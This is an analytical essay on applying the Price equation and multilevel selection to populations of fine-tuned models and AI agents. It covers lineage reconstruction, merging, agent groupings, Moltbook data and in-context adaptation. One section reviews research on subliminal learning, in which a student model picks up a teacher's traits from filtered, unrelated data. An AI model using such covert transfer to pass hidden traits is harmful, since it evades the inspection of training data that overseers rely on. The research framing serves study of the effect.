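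People who upload a model to Hugging Face don't have to name its parent model, and nobody checks the parents they name. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer a model's parent without access to the weights. The method needs only the probability that each model gives to chosen texts, which some services report.

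Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability a model assigns to that task's training examples, and later descendants keep part of that increase. The researchers test each possible parent of a model by comparing the two models' average log-probabilities on examples of every task. A model should differ from its true parent on only one task, the one used in its last round of fine-tuning. It should do better than a grandparent on two tasks, worse than its own child on one, and better than a sibling on one but worse on another.

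TRACE-Edge scores each possible parent of a model by taking the model's largest gain over that parent on any task and subtracting either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. If the model has gained 0.5 on summarization relative to a candidate and changed by at most 0.03 on every other task, the candidate scores at least 0.47. If the model's two largest gains are 0.5 and 0.4, the candidate scores at most 0.1. TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score. A variant, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model has clearly improved since the root and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

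Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each to test both methods. The table gives the fraction of models for which each method found the right parent. A random guess would be right 12.5% to 17% of the time.

| Method | Tested with the training examples | Tested with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Linking models with similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
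| Making every model a child of the root | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An outsider seldom has the original training examples, so the last column is usually the relevant one. In that column, TRACE-Edge misidentifies nearly half the parents and does only slightly better than comparing outputs. A wrong parent distorts the selection term only if its trait differs from the true parent's, but that will happen often in a population with a lot of variation.

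The method also assumes that the analyst has every model in the tree, knows which tasks developers used, and can identify or estimate the root. The first assumption is doubtful for real populations, because developers delete models and keep intermediate checkpoints private. A missing intermediate need not affect the Price equation, which only requires the right ancestor at the first census, but it can cause errors in the reconstructed tree. If a model's parent is missing, the method should choose its grandparent, but the grandparent gets a low score because two tasks separate it from the model.

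Reconstruction is much easier with access to the models' weights. Ogawa and colleagues linked models by the distance between their weights and recovered every link in every tree, but not which end of each link was the parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to estimate how many generations separate two models. The method subtracts the child's weights from the suspected parent's and adds the parent's initial weights, producing a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. A small trained network then combines the child's responses to test inputs with the third model's. The more closely the combination matches the parent's responses, the higher the score.

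In families of a small image-recognition network, scores clustered around 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated pairs scored between 0 and about 0.2. The values vary with the type of model, so an analyst would need some pairs with known ancestry to set the thresholds. Unlike Ogawa's method, this one is useful when an intermediate model is missing, since a score near 0.55 suggests a grandparent.

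### Descendants with several ancestors

The methods so far assume that each model has one parent, but developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction and leave it out of their similarity analysis because that analysis allows each model at most one parent. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges for the same reason. Laufer and colleagues found far fewer merges than other forms of descent in their data, but they note that if merging becomes common, nearly all models on Hugging Face could belong to a single connected family.

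Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, removed the restriction to one ancestor. Their equation allows any pattern of links between the two censuses:

Δz̄ = Cov(a, z) + average of (z′ − z) over all links − Cov(d, z′)

Here z is an ancestor's trait and z′ is a descendant's. For each ancestor, a is its number of links to descendants divided by the average number per ancestor. For each descendant, d is its number of links to ancestors divided by the average number per descendant.

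The formula follows from averaging the traits at both ends of the links. A descendant with two links counts twice, so the average of z′ over links is z̄′ + Cov(d, z′), where z̄′ is the mean trait at the second census. The average of z over links is z̄ + Cov(a, z). Subtracting the second average from the first and rearranging gives the formula. If every descendant has exactly one ancestor, every d is 1, the last covariance is zero, and the formula reduces to the Price equation. A newcomer with no ancestor has a d of 0, so the formula covers new installations as well as merges.

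Another approach is to split each descendant among its ancestors in fractions that add up to 1. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2023) derives a version of the equation that accepts these fractions, for example 0.5 for each of two parents that contribute equally. An ancestor's fitness is then the sum of its fractions, and the transmission term compares each descendant with the average of its ancestors, weighted by those fractions. No third term is necessary because every descendant's fractions have the same total.

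Suppose three models, P, Q and R, share their findings in 90%, 50% and 10% of tasks. A developer copies P and R unchanged and merges P with Q. The merged model shares in 80% of tasks, so the mean sharing rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The table splits this rise of 0.1 in five ways.

| How the analyst counts the merged model's parents | Selection | Transmission | Third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | +0.133 | −0.033 | 0 |
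| Q only | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Half P, half Q | +0.067 | +0.033 | 0 |
| Three-quarters P, one-quarter Q | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One full link to each (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith) | +0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the third row, for example, P has a fitness of 1.5, Q has 0.5 and R has 1. The average of wz is (1.35 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.567, which exceeds the original mean by 0.067. The merged model's expected score is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. It scores 0.8, which is 0.1 higher than expected, and dividing that excess by the three descendants gives the transmission term.

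If a log has room for only one parent, the analyst has to use one of the first two rows, which differ from each other more than any other pair. Even when the log records both parents, the analyst must choose how much to weight each parent. The proportions in the merging recipe are a reasonable default, but a parent that supplies half the model weights may have more or less than half the influence on a particular trait. The analyst should fix the proportions before looking at the merged model's score, because it is easy afterwards to pick the fraction that makes transmission look perfect, as three-quarters does here.

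Distillation creates a similar problem. The new model (the student) may start from one checkpoint and train on texts written by another model (the teacher). Both are ancestors, but they contribute in different ways. Borgstede's equation can represent a teacher's influence by a weight, though he warns that such influence is often hard to measure. One way to estimate the weight for a given trait, such as the sharing rate, is to train four students, one for each pairing of two starting checkpoints with two teachers. If the sharing rate changes with the teacher but hardly at all with the checkpoint, the teacher should get most of the weight for that trait.

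Mixed training data can include texts by people, who are not members of the population. If the analyst attributes 70% of a model's ancestry to earlier models and 30% to human writing, the model counts as 0.7 of a descendant and 0.3 of a newcomer. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* describes Frank's simplified form of Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation, in which a fraction of descendants have no ancestor. The earlier formula for entrants works the same way, with e now including these partial newcomers.

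### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transmit traits that nobody can find in the training texts. In experiments first reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

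The effect requires the student to start from the same base model as the teacher, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026). It may also depend on how developers fine-tune the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA, a common technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called its rank. Transfer was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

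The student's instructions mattered just as much. In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the instructions used in training described the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under the same instructions, but in only 1% when the instructions described it as Qwen. At rank 256, it mentioned wolves in only 18% of answers under the ChatGPT instructions.

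Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. Their evidence is strong for open-weight models, but Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses. Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it can still matter for agent populations, because operators who fine-tune many agents cheaply are likely to use LoRA.

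The student's new trait can also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals or colours and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each possible answer. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In all 30 experimental settings, transfer was stronger between related traits than between unrelated ones. Some of these settings used Python code or solutions to mathematical problems instead of random numbers. Zhao and Zhong used only rank-8 LoRA, so their results do not test Nief and colleagues' claim about full fine-tuning.

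Amjith and colleagues found that a student may pick up its teacher's topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of answers and students of a cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it but only 3% if their teacher hated it.

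In the cat result, both teachers raised the students' rate by more than 30 percentage points, but a parent-offspring regression would miss this influence. If the cat-loving teacher scores 1 and the cat-hating teacher 0, the slope is 0.42 − 0.39 = 0.03, which suggests that students inherit almost nothing from their teachers. Comparing the students with the original model reveals the influence, and so would a trait score that measured how often a student mentions cats, whatever it says about them.

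### What a log of declared parents misses

A typical declaration lists the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from, but not the model that generated the training data. If a child model got a trait from that data, the analyst will see that the child differs from its only recorded parent and include the difference in the transmission term.

Suppose all eight agents in the original log run on the same weights. Before launching the four copies of team A's non-sharer, the operator fine-tunes two of them on code written by one of the sharers. The code contains nothing about sharing, but both copies start to share. Twelve of the twenty copies now share, and the sharing rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

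| Parentage of the two fine-tuned copies | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parent only | 0 | +0.1 |
| Half declared parent, half teacher | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Teacher only | +0.1 | 0 |

If we count only the declared parents, the rise in sharing looks like a copying error that happened to favour it. If we also count the teacher, we find that a sharer had more influence on the second census than its own copies did. This example assumes that a working habit can spread the way a fondness for wolves does. The three 2026 papers tested preferences and topics, so it is an open question whether a habit like sharing would transfer.

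Reading the training data won't identify the teacher, because the original experiments removed everything except numbers from the data and the student still acquired the trait. Ogawa and colleagues' reconstruction won't identify the teacher either, since it looks for the starting checkpoint. But the trait passes only between models that share a base model, which narrows the search to teachers in the student's own family. Amjith and colleagues also describe a method that compares a student's weights with the original model's and translates the difference into words. It identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the training data.

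To attribute part of a model's descent to its teachers, a log must record which model wrote each training text, that model's instructions at the time, and its base model. The log should also record the fine-tuning method and rank, because they affect whether a trait can pass to the student at all. Analysts should score the student under both its training instructions and its deployment instructions. Analysts who used only the deployment instructions could have given the wolf-loving student a score of 1% and concluded that it had inherited nothing.

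## Assigning agents to groups

To split selection into between-group and within-group terms, an analyst has to decide which agents were in the same group at the first census. Most logs contain several labels that could define these groups. For example, a single agent can take tasks from an orchestrator (an agent or program that directs a team), run under an operator's account, use the same base model as thousands of other agents and post in a forum.

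| Label | Where to find it in a log | How members might affect one another's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Team or orchestrator | Launch record, task assignments | Shared notes, divided work, a joint budget |
| Operator account | Billing record, access key | A spending cap that covers all the account's agents |
| Base model | Model name in each request | A rate limit or outage at the provider |
| Forum community | Community name on each post | Reading and acting on one another's posts |
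| Network cluster | Computed from messages or joint tasks | Whatever the ties record, if it changes how many copies agents leave |

The choice of grouping can change both the between-group and within-group terms. In the eight-agent log, suppose one operator runs two of team A's sharers and two of team B's non-sharers, and another operator runs the other four agents. The first operator's agents leave 3, 3, 2 and 2 copies, and the second's leave 3, 4, 1 and 2. Both sets average 2.5 copies and have a sharing rate of 0.5, so the between-group term is zero. The covariance of copies with sharing is +0.25 among the first operator's agents and −0.25 among the second's. These cancel, so the within-group term is also zero. When the analyst groups the same agents by team, the between-group term is +0.075 and the within-group term is −0.075.

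Contextual analysis doesn't work with the operator label. The group average is 0.5 for every agent, and its effect can't be estimated without variation.

### The interaction test

A label is suitable for a multilevel analysis if members affect one another's fitness more than they affect outsiders' fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, gives a strict version of this test. The relation "x's fitness depends on y's character" divides a population into separate groups only if each individual's fitness depends on its own character, dependence always runs in both directions, and x depends on z whenever x depends on y and y depends on z. Real populations rarely meet these conditions exactly, and Godfrey-Smith accepts a reasonable approximation, such as clear groups with a little overlap.

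Fitness here has to mean an agent's number of descendants, not its share of the population. Shares add up to 1, so one agent's growth always reduces everyone else's share, and using shares would put the whole population in a single group.

Some populations have plenty of interaction but no groups. Suppose agents work in a long chain, and each one's success depends only on its own work and that of its immediate neighbours, so the first agent affects the second but not the third. Grouping all agents that are connected, directly or through others, would put the whole chain in one group. Treating each agent and its neighbours as a group would count most agents three times. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case on a grid, where every individual has four neighbours and would belong to five overlapping groups. He concludes that multilevel selection is the wrong description of such a population,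 although altruism can still evolve in it if altruists tend to have altruists as neighbours.

Three kinds of logged event can show that agents affect one another's fitness:

- **Messages** show that one agent could have influenced another. They count only if agents that receive them go on to leave more or fewer copies.
- **Shared budgets** create an effect without any communication, because what one agent spends is no longer available to copy the others.
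- **Joint rewards** link agents' fitness if an operator scores a team as a whole and uses the score to decide how many copies of each member to launch.

A message log alone can leave out important effects that agents have on one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of assistants that work for different users but share one rate-limited service. Heavy use by some assistants slows the service for all of them, even if they never exchange messages, so the relevant group is every assistant that uses the service.

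In the eight-agent log, each agent left one copy plus one for every teammate that shared. This rule accounts for all twenty copies without reference to the operator, so the team label passes the test and there is no evidence for the operator label. With only eight agents, the pattern could still be a coincidence. A stronger test would be to switch off sharing in a few randomly chosen agents and see whether their teammates' copy counts fall while other agents' counts stay the same.

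*Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups* (2022) raises a general objection to tests of this kind. It argues that most theories of group selection require real groups but define them in a way that makes it impossible to test whether they are real. The random experiment partly answers the objection, because the analyst can measure the experiment's effects on every other agent before drawing any group boundaries.

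Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the between-group term measures group effects. *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (Krupp, 2024) points out that Price's split counts some by-products of individual effects as selection between groups, even when the groups consist of interacting individuals. Agents in one team may also behave alike because they read the same instructions, and this similarity is not evidence that they affect one another's fitness.

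### Interaction data from Moltbook

The largest public record of interaction between agents comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic-based communities called submolts.

Submolts look like ready-made groups. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88.3% of the agents that posted in the forum's first twelve days did so in only one submolt. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents for a month and found that 85.6% were active in only one. An analyst could therefore give most agents a single group label.

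But few of these submolts resemble teams. Price and colleagues found that 68.6% had only one agent posting in them. At the other extreme, m/general was so popular that about 32 million of the 52 million possible pairs of posting agents had a submolt in common. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) lists m/general among five default communities that every new agent joins, and membership of a default community is very weak evidence of who affects whom.

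Price and colleagues also looked for clusters in two networks. The first linked agents that had posted in the same submolt, and the second linked agents if one had commented on the other's post.

| | Posted in the same submolt | Commented on a post |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 79 | 56 |
| Agents in the largest cluster | 7,291 | 1,791 |
| Ties between different clusters | 35.2% | 69.6% |

The number of clusters depends partly on a setting in the algorithm. Price and colleagues raised this setting because the default produced a few very large clusters.

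The comment network shows why "more than outsiders" needs a precise definition. A cluster contained 251 agents on average, less than 2% of the network, yet about 30% of ties were within clusters. An agent was therefore much more likely to interact with any given member of its cluster than with any given outsider, but most of its ties were still with outsiders. The total matters more for a multilevel analysis, because a cluster's average trait is a poor measure of an agent's social surroundings when most of the agent's ties are outside the cluster.

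Clustering algorithms also select groups that have many internal ties, so finding such ties afterwards does not test the label. The analyst should find the clusters in one period and test them against copy counts from a later period.

Most interaction on Moltbook went in one direction. Only 1.0% of the ties in the twelve-day comment network were mutual, although the data left out replies to comments and everything after the first hundred comments on a post. Using a month of data, Feng and colleagues found that 2.9% of ties were mutual and that 65.6% of posts received no comments. Over eight months and more than 19 million comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that busy discussions grew wider but hardly any deeper. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments.

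A comment suggests that its author read the post, so the poster may have influenced the commenter. It is weaker evidence that the commenter influenced the poster. An analyst describing an agent's surroundings should therefore look at whose posts the agent commented on, rather than who commented on its posts.

None of these datasets records fitness, and an agent's popularity may not reflect how many copies it has. Counting copies would require launch records from the operators, but Feng and colleagues' data name an owner's account on X for only 35.3% of agents, and one person may control dozens of them.

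### Agents in several groups

Price's split requires groups that don't overlap. If overlap is rare, the analyst can assign each agent to the group it interacts with most. Another option is to divide an agent's membership into fractions that add up to 1. Suppose one of team B's non-sharers spends half its time working with team A, and so counts as half a member of each. Team A then has 4.5 members, with an average of 3.11 copies and a sharing rate of 0.67, and team B has 3.5 members, with an average of 1.71 copies and a sharing rate of 0.29. The between-group term falls from +0.075 to +0.052, and the within-group term rises from −0.075 to −0.052.

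The terms still add up, but each fraction of the agent is assigned its overall fitness of 2, even if one team accounts for most of its copies. If many agents were divided this way, the group averages would mean little.

When overlap is common, it is better to give up group boundaries and calculate a separate average for each agent:

Xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here zⱼ is the trait of another agent j, and aᵢⱼ is the amount of interaction through which j could affect agent i. The sum leaves out agent i itself. If aᵢⱼ is 1 for every teammate and 0 for everyone else, X is the average used in the neighbour approach. With faithful copying, the regression w = α + β₁z + β₂X + error gives

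w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(z, X)

The last term, the partners' contribution to selection, is zero if sharers and non-sharers have equally cooperative partners, however strongly those partners affect fitness. McDonald, Farine and colleagues make the same point about animals in *Assortment and the analysis of natural selection on social traits*, where partners' effects contribute to selection only when individuals' traits correlate with those of their partners.

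Suppose the task records show that each sharer in team A works on twice as many joint tasks with each fellow sharer as with the non-sharer. Each of these sharers' X rises from 2/3 to 4/5, because four of every five of its joint tasks are with another sharer. If all other teammates work together equally, X is 1 for team A's non-sharer, 0 for team B's sharer and 1/3 for each of team B's non-sharers. The average X is then 0.6 for sharers and 0.5 for non-sharers, and Cov(z, X) is 0.025. The regression gives β₁ = −0.27 and β₂ = 2.7. After division by mean fitness, the individual component is −0.027 and the partner component is +0.027, whereas both were zero when all teammates counted equally.

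The weights must not depend on the trait. If they counted the findings an agent reads from each partner, non-sharers would get a weight of zero because they post none, and every agent that read anything would appear to have only sharers as partners. Counting joint tasks or hours worked together avoids this problem.

*Measuring phenotypic assortment in animal social networks* used simulations to compare yes-or-no ties with ties weighted by how often animals associate, and found that weighted ties are more robust. This is a reason to keep counts of how often two agents worked together instead of recording only whether they ever did.

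If a log contains only membership lists, an analyst can use the weighting of Price and colleagues, who divided each tie by k − 1, where k is the number of agents in the community. Suppose an agent belongs to a team of 4 and a forum channel of 41. Each teammate gets a weight of 1/3 and each other channel member 1/40, so the team and the channel count equally. Without this correction, the channel would count over thirteen times as much as the team.

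### Moves and temporary teams

If an agent changes teams between censuses, the copies it leaves reflect conditions in both teams. The simplest solution is to add a census when the agent moves, so that it has one team label in each interval. If moves are too frequent for that, the analyst can weight the agent's partners by the time it spent with each.

How often agents change groups may depend on who initiates the move. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes experiments with eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. The agents did not move to a richer group on their own initiative, even when moving was free. With weaker models, many did join when the richer group invited them first. Operators can also reassign agents at any time, so the log should record who initiated each move. It should also record the agent's trait at the time, because moving sharers into one group changes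 the between-group term in the next interval even if no agent's behaviour has changed.

Groups that exist for only one task can pass the interaction test. Godfrey-Smith describes a life cycle in which individuals form groups, affect one another's fitness and then return to a common pool before new groups form. If an operator decides after each task how many copies to launch, the analyst can treat each task as an interval and each task team as a group. If the operator decides once a month, an agent's fitness reflects all the teams it worked in that month, and the analyst should calculate X as an average over its partners in all those tasks.

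With randomly assembled teams, these averages become more alike as agents complete more tasks. Suppose half the agents in a large population share, and agents work in teams of four. The standard deviation of X is 0.29 after one task but only 0.05 after thirty. With so little variation, the log contains little information about the effect of having cooperative partners.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

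Willis and colleagues simulated how AI assistants might spread among users who play games in temporary groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games with either a Collective or a Selfish attitude, then had each model turn its strategies into code. In every generation, 512 simulated users formed random groups until each had played four games. A user's fitness was its total payoff over those games. Each user was then paired with a random peer from the whole population and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more.

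The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

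Random changes of attitude would keep the Collective share at about 50% if neither attitude had an advantage. Selection therefore worked against the Collective attitude in five of the six cases, but much less strongly in small groups.

Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason for the higher Collective shares in two of the games. Groups made up entirely of Collective agents do well, and a group of four is more likely to be all Collective than a larger group. If half the population is Collective, one in sixteen groups of four is all Collective, but almost no groups of 64 are.

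However, group size also changes how much an agent loses by cooperating. In the public goods game, the group doubles each contribution and divides it equally among its members. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. An agent would therefore lose less by cooperating in a small group even if all groups had the same composition.

The experiment's robustness checks favour this second explanation. Willis and colleagues describe the luck of being in a good group as the signal that multilevel selection acts on, and averaging fitness over more games removes that luck. Yet their results were not sensitive to the number of games. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need each game's membership list and payoffs, because a total over four games cannot be assigned to any one group.

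### Selection inside one table

The boundary of the population matters as much as the boundaries of the groups within it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a six-player game, called a table. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120, there is a probability p that all players lose their remaining units. Unless loss is certain, a player that contributes less than another at the same table has a higher expected payoff.

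Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 in every round. If one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents play together with these contributions, the total is 118 and the table misses its target. At p = 0.9, the Qwen agent then keeps 2.2 units on average and each Gemini agent 2.0, whereas six Gemini agents would have kept 20 each. The Qwen agent ends up with more than the others at its table, but far less than if it had also contributed 2 in the last round.

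Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from the real games to simulate a population in which agents copy more successful ones. When the population was a single table of six, selection favoured Qwen, the lowest contributor. At p = 0.9, tables under this selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with the 76% they would have reached if each model were equally common. In a population of thirty, with tables drawn at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A population of only seven or eight agents was enough to shift selection from Qwen to Gemini.

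A population with one table has only one group, so the between-group term is zero by definition and agents can succeed only at their tablemates' expense. In a larger population, an agent also competes with agents at tables that reached the target. Huynh and colleagues caution that population size also changes the mix of agents at each table and how imitation plays out by chance. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a model from the contest.

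The same problem arises if an analyst has only one team's log. The sharing rate falls from 0.75 to 0.69 in team A and from 0.25 to 0.14 in team B. An analyst with either log alone might conclude that selection is eliminating sharing, although the rate in the whole population stays at 0.5.

### When a team counts as a parent

Multilevel selection 2 requires different records because it counts new groups instead of new individuals. A team that grows from four agents to thirteen has not reproduced. A team whose members join new teams after each task has reproduced only if the new teams descend from it in some identifiable way.

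Before calling a team a parent, an analyst needs the following from the log:

- an identifier for each team that stays the same when members join or leave
- the date and reason for each team's creation and closure
- the source of each new team's members, instructions and shared memory
- a team-level trait, measured in the same way in parent and daughter teams

The log should also include the operator's rule for splitting teams. If the orchestrator automatically divides any team with more than ten agents, the number of daughter teams mostly reflects how much the membership grew. If the operator copies a whole team because its members work well together, the number of daughter teams measures something that counts of individual copies could miss.

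A new team may have several parents. Suppose an operator starts team C with copies of three agents from team A and one from team B, but gives it team B's instructions and shared memory. Three-quarters of C's ancestry comes from A if the analyst counts members. But if the trait being studied is how the team divides its work, and that depends on the instructions, the analyst should assign most of the ancestry to B. The analyst can test whether it depends on the instructions by giving the same ones to teams with different members. As with individual agents, selection among teams has a lasting effect only if new teams resemble their parents.

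### Reporting more than one label

Before calculating any terms, analysts should list every label in the log and record the evidence for and against each. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep the label that gives the most interesting result. The table lists the labels and evidence for the eight-agent log and adds a case in which team A's three sharers run on a newer base model than the other five agents.

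| Label | Evidence that members affect one another's fitness | Between-group | Within-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Copies increase with the number of sharing teammates | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Team, with one agent divided equally between A and B | The same, plus records of its work with both teams | +0.052 | −0.052 |
| Operator | None | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | None | +0.06 | −0.06 |

Grouping agents by base model produces terms almost as large as grouping them by team, although the log contains no evidence that agents on the same model affect one another. An analyst should report results for every label the evidence supports, and list the rejected labels with the reasons for rejecting them.

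More than one label can be defensible. If each operator had a fixed budget for copies, agents under the same account would compete for it, and the analyst would report the zeros for the operator label alongside the team results. The analyst could then conclude that teams with more sharers grew faster, but not that operators with more sharers did, because both operators had the same sharing rate.

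## Separating in-context adaptation from selection

An agent's behaviour can change while its weights and startup files stay the same, because a language model's output depends on all the text in its prompt context, including instructions, memory files, and messages from users or other agents. This is called in-context adaptation. For example, an agent that reads its teammates' findings every day may begin to post its own. New copies won't have this habit if they start without those messages, but an analyst who scores agents on what they do at the first census will count this habit as part of the trait.

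### An inherited part and a context part

The analyst can write the measured trait as a sum, z = a + c. The inherited part, a, is the agent's score with a blank context, meaning one that contains only what a new copy would start with. The context part, c, is the difference that everything else in the context makes. An agent that shares in 70% of its daily tasks but in only 40% of tasks with a blank context has a = 0.4 and c = 0.3.

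The covariance with fitness splits in the same way:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w, a) + Cov(w, c)

So do the between-group and within-group terms, and the transmission term splits into E(wΔa)/w̄ and E(wΔc)/w̄.

Biologists separate genes from environment for the same reason. Birds that lay early in the season tend to have more offspring, and laying date is partly heritable, yet later generations often don't lay any earlier. The usual explanation, according to *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque, 2022), is that a favourable environment puts some birds in better condition, and those birds both lay earlier and raise more young. In the notation used here, Cov(w, c) is positive and Cov(w, a) is close to zero.

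### The eight-agent log after a week

Suppose the analyst scores the eight agents after a week of work, before the operator copies any. Team A's non-sharer has been reading three teammates' findings and now shares its own half the time. Team B's sharer has teammates who share nothing, and it now shares only half the time. The operator then launches the same numbers of copies as before, starts each with a blank context and shuts down the originals.

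Team A's average trait is now 0.875 instead of 0.75, and team B's is 0.125 instead of 0.25. The covariance across teams is 0.28125, so the between-group term is 0.28125/2.5 = +0.1125. The covariance of copies with sharing is −0.09375 within each team (11/4 − 3.25 × 0.875 for team A and 0.5/4 − 1.75 × 0.125 for team B), so the within-group term is −0.09375/2.5 = −0.0375.

The four copies of team A's non-sharer never share, so its Δz is −0.5. The one copy of team B's sharer always shares, so its Δz is +0.5. The average of wΔz is (−2 + 0.5)/8 = −0.1875, and the transmission term is −0.075. This term is nonzero even though the copying had no errors. *Derivation of the Price equation* notes that it can also reflect offspring living in a different environment from their parents.

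| Part of the trait | Between-group | Within-group | Transmission | Change in sharing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited (a) | +0.075 | −0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Context (c) | +0.0375 | +0.0375 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Measured (z) | +0.1125 | −0.0375 | −0.075 | 0 |

The inherited tendencies and the numbers of copies are the same as in the original log. But an analyst who had only the last row would report selection of +0.075 for sharing, offset by a copying process that reduces sharing.

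Contextual analysis has the same problem. The regression w = 1.5 − 2z + 4Z fits the new scores perfectly. The coefficient on an agent's own trait changes from −1 to −2 because teammates who differ by one copy now differ by only half a unit of sharing. The group component rises from +0.1 to +0.225, and the individual component falls from −0.1 to −0.15.

### Three ways that context distorts the result

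The terms changed in this example because teammates who read the same messages became more alike. This shrinks the differences within teams, but its effect on the between-group term depends on what the agents converge on. If every agent moved halfway toward its team's average, the team averages and the between-group term (+0.075) would stay the same, and the within-group term would halve. If agents instead adopted the behaviour of their team's majority, the team averages would also move apart. With complete conformity, everyone in team A would share and nobody in team B would, so the between-group term would be +0.15, the within-group term would be zero, and contextual analysis would be impossible.

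Teammates may also be alike because someone put similar agents together. Edelaar and colleagues describe grasshoppers that choose ground matching their colour, so dark ones live on dark ground and pale ones on pale ground. A biologist could mistake this pattern for insects changing colour to match the ground. For agents, researchers can distinguish the two explanations using scores from before a team starts work.

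Success can also change an agent's context, and therefore its trait. Suppose eight agents have identical weights and files, and each shares its findings half the time when its context is blank. Four of them get easy tasks by chance. Users thank those four for their findings, and the four begin to share 70% of the time. The operator, pleased with their results, makes three copies of each of them and two of each of the others. The covariance of copies with sharing is 0.05, so the selection term is 0.05/2.5 = +0.02, even though there are no inherited differences for selection to act on. If the copies start with blank contexts, the transmission term is −0.12, and the mean sharing rate falls from 0.6 back to 0.5.

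If the operator saves an agent's context and gives it to the agent's copies, they inherit the behaviour it acquired. Suppose each copy in the eight-agent log receives its original's memory file, and the file preserves the new habit completely. The four copies of team A's non-sharer and the one copy of team B's sharer share half the time, so the sharing rate at the second census is 11.5/20 = 0.575. The transmission term is zero, and the selection term of +0.075 now measures a lasting change.

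If the analyst had scored the same agents when they were created, the selection term would have been zero and the transmission term would have been the whole +0.075, because the agents acquired their new habits after the first census. Edelaar and colleagues treat the inheritance of parents' beneficial responses as a driver of adaptive evolution distinct from natural selection. Which term of the equation includes the effect of this inheritance depends on when the analyst measures the trait.

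### How much agents adapt on Moltbook

These distortions are small if agents hardly change. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for such changes in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, from its launch to February 8, 2026. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were.

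| Possible change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift over time | The first and second halves of an agent's posts, for agents with at least ten | Modest drift, smaller in more active agents, with no common direction |
| Response to votes | Whether the next ten posts moved toward the best-rated 30% of the previous ten and away from the worst-rated 30% | About zero on average, as when the researchers shuffled the votes |
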